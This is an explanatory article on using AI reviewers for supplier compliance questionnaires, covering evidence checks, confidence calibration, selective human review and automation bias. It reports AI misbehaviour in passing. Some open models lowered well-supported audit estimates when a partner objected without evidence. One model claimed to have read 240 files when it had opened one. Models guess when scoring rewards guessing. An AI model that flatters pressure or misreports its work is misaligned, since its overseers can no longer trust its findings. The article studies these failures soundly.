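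Wang then had someone dispute the 371 supported estimates without offering new evidence. When the client's chief financial officer asked for a lower estimate, no model yielded significantly, and only 2 of the 371 estimates were lowered. But when the partner in charge of the audit called the estimate too high, two of the open models usually lowered it, Gemma in all 38 trials and Qwen3.8 27B in 43 of 48. The commercial models seldom lowered their estimates for anyone, though they raised them in 25% of trials when the partner asked for a more cautious figure. A company that runs a small open model to keep its suppliers' documents in-house should test how the model responds when one of the company's own managers disagrees with a flag.

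These results are encouraging, but Wang cites another study that seems to show the opposite. Balakavi (2026), in *Persuaded, Not Informed*, had models read transcripts of 100 simulated sales calls and decide whether each deal was workable. In 31 of the calls, the sales representative assured the customer the price or the installation date would fit, although the company's price list or installation rules showed that it wouldn't. Seven models, including Claude Fable 5.1, approved between 87% and 97% of those deals.

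The difference most likely comes from what the models could read. The misled models had only the transcript, not the records that contradicted the representative. Wang's models had a file listing the documents for each part of the explanation, which showed that one part had none. Balakavi describes the failure as persuasion because a false assurance accompanied nearly all the unworkable deals. But only three deals without an assurance are left for comparison, and no model can know a price it hasn't seen. A careful model could still have answered that it couldn't tell, but the task was to identify which requirements a deal failed, and the scoring gave no credit for "cannot tell".

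An AI reviewer that sees only the answer is in the same position as the sales models. Attachments bring it closer to Wang's auditor, but they don't solve everything. When Balakavi gave the records to GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, it caught more of the failures but rejected so many good deals that its share of fully correct answers fell from 41% to 18%. The best results came when the model only extracted quantities, budgets and dates from the transcript, and ordinary code compared them with the price list and the rules. This caught 28 of the 31 bad deals. Balakavi works for a company that sells software built this way. The method needs rules exact enough to program, and some questionnaire checks qualify, such as whether a certificate has expired or an audit report covers the right months.

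### Checking each claim against the evidence

An AI reviewer can check each claim in an answer separately before it issues a finding. For the payroll company's sentence about encrypting all customer data, with metadata included as Risk Ledger requires, the result might look like this:

| Claim | What the file contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The production database is encrypted | An auditor's test in the SOC 2 report | Supported |
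| The backups are encrypted | A note on page 63 that they are not | Contradicted |
| Metadata is encrypted | Nothing | No evidence supplied |

Liu and Gao's separate check used much the same three results. It wrongly refuted 2% of the true assurances but 45% of the true warnings. A company could therefore use such a check to test suppliers' claims, but shouldn't let it dismiss flags automatically.

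Each result needs a citation, because a model's statement that it has checked is itself an unsupported claim. In one test in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 files of mathematical proofs in full, when it had opened only one. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) describes an AI policy auditor that must quote short, exact passages. Its reports present the source text, the other evidence and the model's own claims separately, which makes invalid citations easier to spot. Ordinary software can then confirm that a quoted sentence appears on the cited page.

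Requiring citations made little difference to the verdicts in Brown and colleagues' experiment. The false claim overturned 18% of correct verdicts without the requirement and 16% with it. Citations mainly help whoever checks them. Naming the author of each cited passage also helps, because it makes the supplier's own words stand out.

"No evidence supplied" should be a separate flag. If the AI reviewer has to choose between "problem" and "no problem", it will either clear unsupported claims or flag them alongside real contradictions, and an analyst who sees hundreds of identical flags may stop reading them. A separate flag also lets the software request the missing document from the supplier without involving an analyst. The team may still accept some answers without evidence, such as one about the visitor log at reception, and its records will then show that it did.

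## Does the AI's stated confidence show which findings to check?

In the example of 10,000 answers, the AI reviewer clears 9,100, including 75 with problems it missed. Few teams have time to recheck all 9,100. But a language model can give a confidence with each finding, such as "cleared, 97% sure", so a team might save time by checking only the findings with low confidence.

The AI's stated confidence shows which findings to check only if it is calibrated and is lower for wrong findings than for right ones. Calibrated means that about 90% of the findings stated at 90% confidence are right. Researchers call the second property "discrimination".

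A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check first. In the example, 95% of the answers are sound, so a model that clears every answer with 95% confidence is right exactly as often as its confidence implies. But it misses all 500 problems, and its confidence is the same for every answer.

An AI reviewer can also be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated on flags. The reviewer in the example gets 94.5% of its findings right. If it stated 94.5% confidence in every finding, it would be perfectly calibrated overall, even though 99.2% of its clearances and only 47% of its flags are right. A buyer should therefore ask for separate calibration figures for flags and clearances.

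### Measuring calibration and ranking

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. A tester sorts the findings into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model states 95% for 600 findings, of which 88% are right, and 70% for another 400, of which 72% are right:

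expected calibration error = 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 5 percentage points

Of the 600 confident findings, 72 are wrong, whereas a confidence of 95% implies only 30 errors. The other 400 findings contain 112 errors, so a team that checks only those 400 will find at most 61% of the 184 total errors.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the result also depends on how the tester draws the groups, and that a model can bring it close to zero by always stating its average accuracy. The Brier score doesn't reward that trick in the same way. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right finding as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. But it depends heavily on how hard the test is. The model that clears everything at 95% would score 0.0475, which looks excellent.

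AUROC is the common measure of how well confidence ranks right findings above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right finding has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Overstating every confidence by the same amount doesn't change a model's AUROC.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC, which measures discrimination, less useful in deployment because it doesn't show whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) recommends putting discrimination first. Yona and colleagues have the stronger case when the goal is to choose which findings to check. A team that knows its AI reviewer is right 88% of the time when it states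 95% confidence can read 95% as 88%, but no such correction helps the team choose if right and wrong findings have the same stated confidence.

### Where the number comes from

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text, called a token. If a finding is a single word, "clear" or "flag", software can read the probability the model gave that word. Customers can't see these probabilities for many commercial models.

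Users can ask any model to state its confidence, but the number varies with the wording of the request. Alternatively, they can show the model its own finding in a new request and ask whether it is true. Research cited by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by the user, so it may help to present the finding as somebody else's.

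Software can also run the same review several times and use the share of matching verdicts as the confidence score, but a mistake that the model repeats every time will get the highest score.

Finally, a developer can train a separate scorer on findings that people have already marked right or wrong. The scorer can use anything that helps predict errors, such as the length of the answer or the number of passages retrieved. It may do worse on a questionnaire unlike those in its training data.

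Early results were encouraging. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were in the right format. The team also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the predictions were less well calibrated there.

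Token probabilities seem to be less reliable in chat models trained on people's ratings of their answers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that asking these models to state their confidence as a number usually worked better than using token probabilities, and often halved the expected calibration error. However, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that the stated numbers were far too high. Better prompts reduced the calibration error considerably, but predicting which answers were wrong remained difficult. Running the model several times helped predict which ones were wrong.

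### Why models guess instead of abstaining

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model that guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains, and developers select and train models with such scores in mind.

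Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if it is more than some threshold t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right:

expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score for guessing is above zero exactly when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

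The same team tested this on four leading models of late 2025 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each received 4,326 factual questions, with the scoring rule stated in the prompt. The models abstained more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not nearly enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is the score a program would get by always abstaining.

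In a simple consistency check, the model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. With a penalty of 1 point, this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30.

These questions mostly test a model's memory, whereas an AI reviewer works from documents, so it may be less overconfident. But a prompt that allows only "flag" or "clear" encourages guessing, just as a benchmark does when it gives no credit for abstaining. A team can add "cannot tell" as a verdict and state the penalty for missing a problem, but the model may still abstain less often than that penalty warrants.

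### How recent models compare

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models for an answer and a confidence on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some required careful calculation or spatial reasoning. Others were nearly impossible without looking something up, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875.

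Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 scored by the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than calibrated guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer models, did worst, at 0.367. It stated a confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100% for nearly every answer. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation. Newer models have since replaced the top scorers, but scores varied enough between models that it is worth repeating any calibration test after a vendor switches to a cheaper one.

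Stated confidence may be especially unreliable in small models that run on a company's own computers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when just asked for a percentage, state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Token probabilities, which the model calculates for each piece of text it writes, separate right from wrong answers much better, and a company that runs an open model itself can read them.

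How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy depends as much on the task as on the model. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested six open models on eight datasets for extracting names and data fields, answering questions and classifying. Average confidence stayed between 74% and 97%, while error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. The models were most overconfident on the tasks they did worst. An AI reviewer's confidence may therefore be a good guide to its accuracy when it extracts the date of an audit report, but a poor one when it judges whether the report is good enough.

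*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. It found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in their internal calculations that was almost unrelated to the signal behind their stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the accuracy signal improved calibration a good deal, but this requires access to the model's internals, which buyers of a finished product rarely have.

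Buyers can't look up these figures either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. No published test seems to measure calibration on questionnaire findings.

### Selective review

In selective review, a person checks every finding below a chosen confidence, the threshold, and the organisation accepts the rest unchecked. The tool in the FRC's contract example works partly like this when it passes ambiguous contracts to the auditor. Suppose the 9,100 clearances divide as follows:

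| Stated confidence | Clearances | Missed problems | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 500 | 35 | 7% |
| 80–95% | 1,600 | 15 | 0.9% |
| Above 95% | 7,000 | 25 | 0.4% |

If a person catches every missed problem they look at (which is optimistic), the possible thresholds give these results:

| What the person checks | Share left unchecked | Miss rate among unchecked clearances |
|---|---|---|
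| Nothing | 100% | 0.82% |
| Clearances below 80% | 95% | 0.47% |
| Clearances up to 95% | 77% | 0.36% |

Plotting the last two columns against each other for every possible threshold gives a risk–coverage curve, where coverage is the share left unchecked. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies this method to software that reads financial documents. It warns that an accuracy figure for the accepted cases means little without the coverage, and recommends also reporting how many critical errors remain among those cases and how much work goes to people.

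The invented confidence scores are quite useful for finding errors. The 500 least confident clearances contain 35 missed problems, while 500 picked at random would contain about four. But most clearances are in the most confident group, so it still contains a third of all missed problems, and its miss rate is nearly half the overall rate.

The ranking in this example has an AUROC of about 0.76. That is realistic for factual questions, where Yona and colleagues found that published results mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28%. In questionnaire review, those answers aren't lost, but a person has to read them.

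Problems are much rarer in the questionnaire example, so a person would read a smaller share. To bring the miss rate below 0.5%, a perfect ranking would need someone to check just 30 clearances. The ranking above may need up to 500. Kotte derives the general minimum for a set of outputs that are each either right or wrong:

smallest share to check = (current error rate − target) / (1 − target)

If a model has an error rate of 24% and the target is 10% among the outputs people don't check, they have to check at least 15.6% of its outputs, even if its confidence scores identify errors perfectly. A buyer can calculate this minimum before paying for a better confidence score.

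The source of the confidence score can greatly affect how many cases can go unchecked. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) used Claude Opus to read a balanced sample of cases and required 95% accuracy among those left unchecked. With the model's own probability, almost no cases could go unchecked, partly because so many had nearly the same probability. A separately calibrated score that combined several signals allowed 42% to go unchecked. For questionnaires, a team should set a limit on missed problems rather than a target for overall accuracy.

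Having the model check its own answers is less dependable. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), replacing average token probabilities with a self-check cut a small Qwen model's error rate on science questions from 37% to 27%, with 80% of answers accepted. On a test built around common misconceptions, the error rate fell only from 44% to 40%, and another measure based on token probabilities did better.

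Selective review also needs a second reader who is better than the first. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a small specialised model sent its least confident answers to the larger Gemma 4 31B. On its own, the small model was right 92.7% of the time, and Gemma 87.5%. Sending a tenth of the answers to Gemma gave a combined accuracy of 93.4%, but sending half reduced it to 87.7%. Sending answers to a tired analyst who doesn't know the subject could also reduce accuracy.

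### What a conformal guarantee covers

It is better to set a confidence threshold using findings whose correct verdicts are known than to pick 95% because it sounds high. Conformal methods use these labelled findings to set a threshold with a statistical limit on the error rate, without assuming anything about how the model works.

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) apply a closely related method to models that judge whether answers to factual questions are correct. For each possible threshold, they count the verdicts the model would issue and how many of those are wrong. From these counts they calculate the highest plausible error rate, then choose the threshold that accepts the most verdicts while keeping that rate below the target.

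Suppose a team has labelled 500 clearances above a confidence threshold and finds one missed problem. The observed miss rate is 0.2%, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is just under 1%. The threshold would pass if the tolerable error rate were 1%, but fail if it were 0.5%.

Trying many thresholds and picking the best makes it more likely that the chosen one did well by chance. Badshah and colleagues therefore also report a stricter version that corrects for this. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* has a simpler rule, which is to choose the threshold on one set of labelled cases and then test it once on another.

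When their system is unsure about an answer, it first searches the web and judges the answer again with the new evidence. It abstains and leaves the case to a person only if it is still unsure. An AI reviewer could similarly search the supplier's file again or request a missing document. If its confidence is low because it missed a passage, another search may find that passage, but if the supplier's answer is vague, only the supplier can clarify it.

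Badshah and colleagues aim to keep the error rate below the target with high probability, say for 95 out of 100 teams that each label their own sample. Other conformal methods guarantee this only on average across such teams. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) uses this weaker guarantee and notes that a particular sample can therefore produce a threshold with an error rate above the target. Neither guarantee applies to an individual clearance.

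Both also assume that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. This assumption can fail when a supplier is new, the questionnaire is revised, the model is updated, or drafting software makes every answer sound confident. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another. In 14 of the 16 transfers where the model's overall error rate was above the target, the error rate among accepted outputs was also above it.

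For AI judges, *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests monitoring drift and recalculating the threshold when the drift becomes too large. In Kotte's experiments, continually adjusting the threshold helped when conditions changed gradually, but not when the dataset changed abruptly. The adjustment also requires someone to find out whether accepted outputs were right. In questionnaire review, usually nobody finds out whether a clearance was wrong if no one read it.

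A set of 10,000 answers from 50 suppliers is less informative than 10,000 unrelated answers, because one misread document can cause a dozen errors at the same supplier. The team should therefore use some suppliers' answers to set the threshold and other suppliers' answers to test it. If it splits each supplier's answers between the two sets, the test answers will be too similar to the ones used to set the threshold.

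### How people read the model's confidence

Many products show only a finding and an explanation, without a confidence score, and leave the analyst to judge how reliable the finding is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. The researchers showed 301 participants answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, with the models' explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

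On the multiple-choice questions, people overestimated the models' accuracy and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their ratings had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. A long explanation for a clearance may therefore lead an analyst to rely on it more without good reason.

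The wording of the explanations strongly affected participants' ratings, which were lower when an explanation began with "I am not sure" and higher when it began with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. These ratings were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better, but participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

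The participants mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, and the models are old. A compliance analyst with the cited page open has more information for judging a finding. But the result is still a good reason to show a tested confidence score next to each finding and keep the explanation short.

### Ordering the work and skipping part of it

A team can use the AI's stated confidence to decide which findings to read first. This only requires that low-confidence findings be wrong more often than others. If confidence predicts errors less well for a new supplier, the team will read some findings later than it should, but it will still read them. To test the ranking, a team can take findings it has already checked, sort them by confidence, and see what share of the errors fall in the lowest tenth.

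The AI's stated confidence alone doesn't justify leaving a group of findings unchecked. The team needs to know the group's error rate, and a label of "97% sure" doesn't establish it. Testing a confidence threshold on labelled findings from the team's own suppliers can give an error rate that holds for a while, and random checks of confident clearances can show whether it still does. The same applies when a team checks findings in order of confidence and stops when time runs out, because the unread findings are then a group left unchecked on the basis of stated confidence.

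Even a well-tested confidence threshold can miss problems when the model or the people who labelled the test cases lacked the relevant information. If the search never retrieved page 63, nothing on that page can lower the model's confidence about the payroll company's backups. The labellers also can't find problems that leave no trace in the file, so those problems don't count as errors in the test.

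The order of review shouldn't depend on confidence alone, either. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), which deals with limited review budgets, distinguishes the risk that an answer is wrong from the value of reviewing it. One of its measures gives no credit where there is no fixed rule for repairing the error. For a questionnaire team, the harm an error could do also matters. If the AI clears the payroll company's backups with 97% confidence and its visitor log with 70%, the backups may still deserve attention first.

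## How well do people catch an AI reviewer's mistakes?

Choosing the right findings to check helps only if the checker notices the errors in them. The human detection rate is the share of the AI reviewer's errors that a person notices when checking the findings that contain them. In the example of 10,000 answers, the AI reviewer cleared 9,100 and missed 75 problems among them. An analyst who checked all 9,100 would find 60 of those problems at a detection rate of 80%, but only 15 at a rate of 20%.

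Nobody seems to have measured how often people catch an AI reviewer's mistakes on compliance questionnaires. In experiments on other kinds of checking, people caught from about 20% to about 80% of mistakes, so any estimate for compliance analysts depends heavily on which experiments resemble their work.

### Accepting an error and overlooking one

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) traces research on automation bias, people's tendency to check a machine's output too little, back to aviation. It cites Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) for the idea that people can blindly trust automated suggestions instead of searching for information themselves.

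An analyst who accepts a false flag might ask the payroll company for evidence it has already supplied. One who accepts a wrong clearance might glance at page 41 of the SOC 2 report, see the word "encryption" and approve the answer. An analyst can also miss a problem by never opening the answer because the AI reviewer didn't flag it.

The product's design partly determines which of these happens. A green tick beside every cleared answer encourages the analyst to agree, while a list of flags gives the analyst no reason to open the other answers. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) write in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that people searching through text or images may also tire and look only at what the AI has highlighted.

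Goddard and colleagues (2012), who reviewed medical studies, proposed counting the cases in which clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues put the published rates at 6% to 11%. This measure includes only errors that somebody accepted, so it misses problems that nobody looked for.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A good AI reviewer leaves few errors to find, and this makes each of them harder to notice. Suppose that something strikes the analyst as slightly odd in 60% of the wrong clearances and 10% of the right ones. If half of all clearances were wrong, that impression would be justified 86% of the time, and the analyst would soon learn to follow it up. With only 75 wrong clearances among 9,100, it arises for 45 wrong clearances and about 900 right ones:

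share of odd impressions that lead to an error = 45 / (45 + 902) ≈ 5%

An analyst who finds nothing nineteen times out of twenty will start to ignore the sense that something is wrong. The analyst then catches a smaller share of the errors, despite knowing as much as before. Researchers who study visual search tasks, such as luggage screening, call this the prevalence effect.

A lack of feedback makes the problem worse. A wrong clearance has no consequences on the day the analyst approves it, and may never have any, so the approval feels like a success.

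Experiments seldom reproduce these conditions, because with one error per hundred items, a researcher would need a huge number of items to measure how often people catch the errors. In most of the experiments below, the AI was wrong about half the time. People would probably catch a smaller share of the mistakes made by an AI reviewer whose clearances are wrong less than 1% of the time.

### What recent experiments measured

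The largest of these experiments used a task similar to checking citations. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited 2,784 people online and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure for one year and one category of emissions, which the researchers had chosen themselves but presented as the AI's answer. Participants had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

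Participants caught 82% of simple misspellings, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the task's rules, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

An analyst who opens page 41 will therefore probably notice if a quotation is wrong or describes a different system. Deciding whether the passage meets a requirement that includes metadata is more like applying the rules. A trained analyst should do this better than people who had just read three screens of instructions, but also has to keep track of far more requirements.

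Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without the AI's figures, so their experiment measures how well people check the AI's answers but not how much those answers swayed them. Shaw and Nave (2026), at the Wharton School, included such a group in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. 121 people worked alone, and the others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

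People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. These averages understate its influence, because participants left the chatbot unopened on nearly half of the puzzles. When they opened it and it was wrong, they rejected its answer only 20% of the time. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

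Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 20% figure is probably too low for questionnaire review. The chatbot's wrong answer was the intuitive one, and people working alone also answered incorrectly more than half the time. Participants also had no document to check, and in this experiment they earned nothing extra for being right.

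Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 professionals, nearly all pathologists and more than half with over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working system whose estimates were very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the others. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum needed for a particular DNA test.

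In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to the wrong side when the AI was wrong. In 29 others, the AI helped an expert switch from wrong to right. By this count the AI did slightly more harm than good, but on average it brought the estimates closer to the truth. When experts had no time limit, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

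The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't mean that experts catch 93% of an AI's errors. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold for 5 of the 20 images, the experts would have seen such an error 140 times, and the 38 switches would be 27% of those. The AI may not have caused all 38, because some experts might have changed their minds on a second viewing without it, and no group tested this.

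### When auditors ignore a good warning

Besides catching errors, analysts have to act on the flags that are right. In *Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues tested whether auditors act on correct flags. They gave 173 audit practitioners the results of a data analysis in which a company's sales looked normal except for one inconsistency that could indicate fraud. In the scenario, some participants had developed the analysis themselves and others had inherited it from a colleague.

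AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that 54% of auditors who had developed the fraud test pursued the warning by asking for more work and going to their supervisor or the company's management, compared with 26% of those who had inherited the test. Li and colleagues suggest that people feel less ownership of a test someone else designed.

Nearly every compliance analyst uses an AI reviewer that someone else built, usually a vendor. In the example of 10,000 answers, the AI reviewer correctly flags 425 of the 500 real problems, a recall of 85%. If analysts pursued only 26% of those correct flags, they would act on about 110 of the problems. Analysts would probably pursue a larger share, because the auditors had to spot an oddity in a data analysis, whereas a flag states the problem and usually gives a reason.

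Among those who had inherited the analysis, a memo explaining how it came about raised the share from 26% to 34%. If the three groups were about equal in size, that gain is roughly five people, and a simple comparison of the two percentages can't rule out chance, though the press release calls the result "substantially better". Explaining to analysts how their AI reviewer works takes little effort, so it is still worth trying.

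Some experienced auditors resist AI more actively. According to an article from the Illinois CPA Society (2026), they react defensively to AI-backed advice because they feel threatened. They built their careers on judgement and scepticism, which AI seems to devalue. This resistance is harmful when the advice is good. If a specialist uses AI to show that management's estimate is too optimistic and the auditor discounts the advice, the estimate stands.

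Psychologists call the general tendency algorithm aversion. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed humans. The opposite can happen if a tool looks impressive. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment suggesting that a tool's apparent sophistication can bias auditors' judgement.

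Whether people rely on a tool too much or too little seems to depend largely on the experience and confidence they bring to the task. In the pathology experiment, people with more experience and more confidence in their unaided estimates gave the AI less weight. People without a view of their own have little to compare with the AI's answer. Experience of the tool's errors should matter too, but the evidence is mixed. Beck and colleagues showed half of their participants three wrong figures at the start, and this group was no better at catching later errors than participants who had seen three correct ones.

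The same analyst could easily make both mistakes. In the example, 475 of the 900 flags are false, and the analyst finds this out by following them up. The 75 missed problems rarely come to light. So the analyst sees daily evidence that flags can be wrong but almost none that clearances can be, and may dismiss some correct flags while approving every wrong clearance.

### Do experts do better at their own work?

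A compliance manager might object that online participants solving puzzles reveal little about professionals whose jobs depend on the result, and there is some support for this. Ziadeh and Knoche counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that found little or none. In five of the nine, paid online participants did tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used people with relevant expertise but gave them work unlike their own.

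That leaves three studies in which experts did realistic tasks, and these found much weaker evidence of the bias. The four studies with little or no bias all used experts on realistic tasks too. (The count is approximate, since the list of nine includes one study twice and the breakdown adds up to ten.)

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. But most of the studies that found the bias also used predictions about the future, which are harder to check than present facts, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the people and how much to the task. Either explanation is mildly encouraging for a compliance team, since questionnaire review mostly concerns present facts.

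Counting studies, though, gives a small study that found nothing the same weight as a large one that found a strong effect, and studies of experts tend to be small because experts are hard to recruit. Weak automation bias also doesn't guarantee a high detection rate, because an expert who isn't swayed by the AI can still miss what it left out.

The conditions that seem to protect experts can also fade during a working day. An analyst reviewing an important supplier's backup arrangements knows the subject and cares about the answer. By the 150th answer from a low-risk supplier, the same analyst may behave more like an online study participant who wants to finish. Ziadeh and Knoche cite research in which people relied more on AI when the task contained more information, so long attachments to a questionnaire may also increase reliance.

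### Which remedies work

**Deciding before seeing the AI's answer.** Ziadeh and Knoche conclude from several studies that people rely more on a recommendation if they see it before forming a view. Forming one first can lead to more appropriate reliance and more accurate decisions, but people may still move towards the AI's answer. The pathologists had all made their own estimates two weeks earlier, and on average they still moved about halfway towards the AI's, although many had probably forgotten their estimates by then.

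The remedy gives up most of the time savings on questionnaires, because the analyst has to read the answer and its evidence without help. But if the software stores the analyst's first verdict, a colleague can look at any disagreement with the AI reviewer, even if the analyst later gives in.

**Showing the source passages.** In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online participants evaluated an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen, then either use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

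Putting the documents on the same screen seems to have made people much more likely to read them. In the experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas people in earlier studies followed links to outside sources only 10–28% of the time. An AI reviewer should therefore show the cited passage beside the finding, with enough surrounding text to reveal an exception.

Participants declined to use 64% of the wrong verdicts, but they also declined 27% of the correct ones, and they could choose more research without having spotted an error. An analyst who did the same with the 9,100 clearances would stop 48 of the 75 missed problems and send about 2,400 sound answers for further work. The experiment had no group without the documents, so it can't show how many errors the documents helped people catch.

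**Explanations.** Warren and colleagues gave some participants an explanation of the verdict, others an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest neither. People liked having the explanations, but these made no significant difference to how often they relied on right or wrong verdicts. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that received one. A fluent explanation can apparently lead people to skip some of the evidence it describes.

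A more promising approach is to have the AI argue both sides. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong but brought no overall advantage. That trade-off may still suit a team that fears missed problems much more than false flags. For each important answer it clears, an AI reviewer could show the best case against clearing it.

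In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants searched the internet to verify the model's answers and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. If analysts told to look into a finding mainly search for confirmation, they may therefore also become more confident in it, even when it is wrong.

**Incentives and feedback.** Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference. In a separate experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid one group 20 cents for each right answer, with a chance to win $20, and told them immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling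 right answers from wrong ones.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Feedback seems more likely to be the cause, since money alone had no effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment, but the two experiments used quite different tasks and payment schemes. Feedback is also harder to provide than money in questionnaire review, because usually nobody knows which clearances were wrong. To give feedback, a team would have to mix in answers whose correct verdict it already knew. Even with both incentives and feedback, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

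**Time limits.** The experiments give no reason to impose a deadline. When Shaw and Nave allowed 30 seconds per puzzle, people working without the chatbot solved 33% instead of 47%. Among frequent users of the chatbot, accuracy on puzzles where it was wrong fell from 20% to 12%. The pathologists had ten seconds per image for half of their images. They switched from right to wrong 19 times both with and without the limit, but with it their estimates in those cases were off by 28 percentage points instead of 19.

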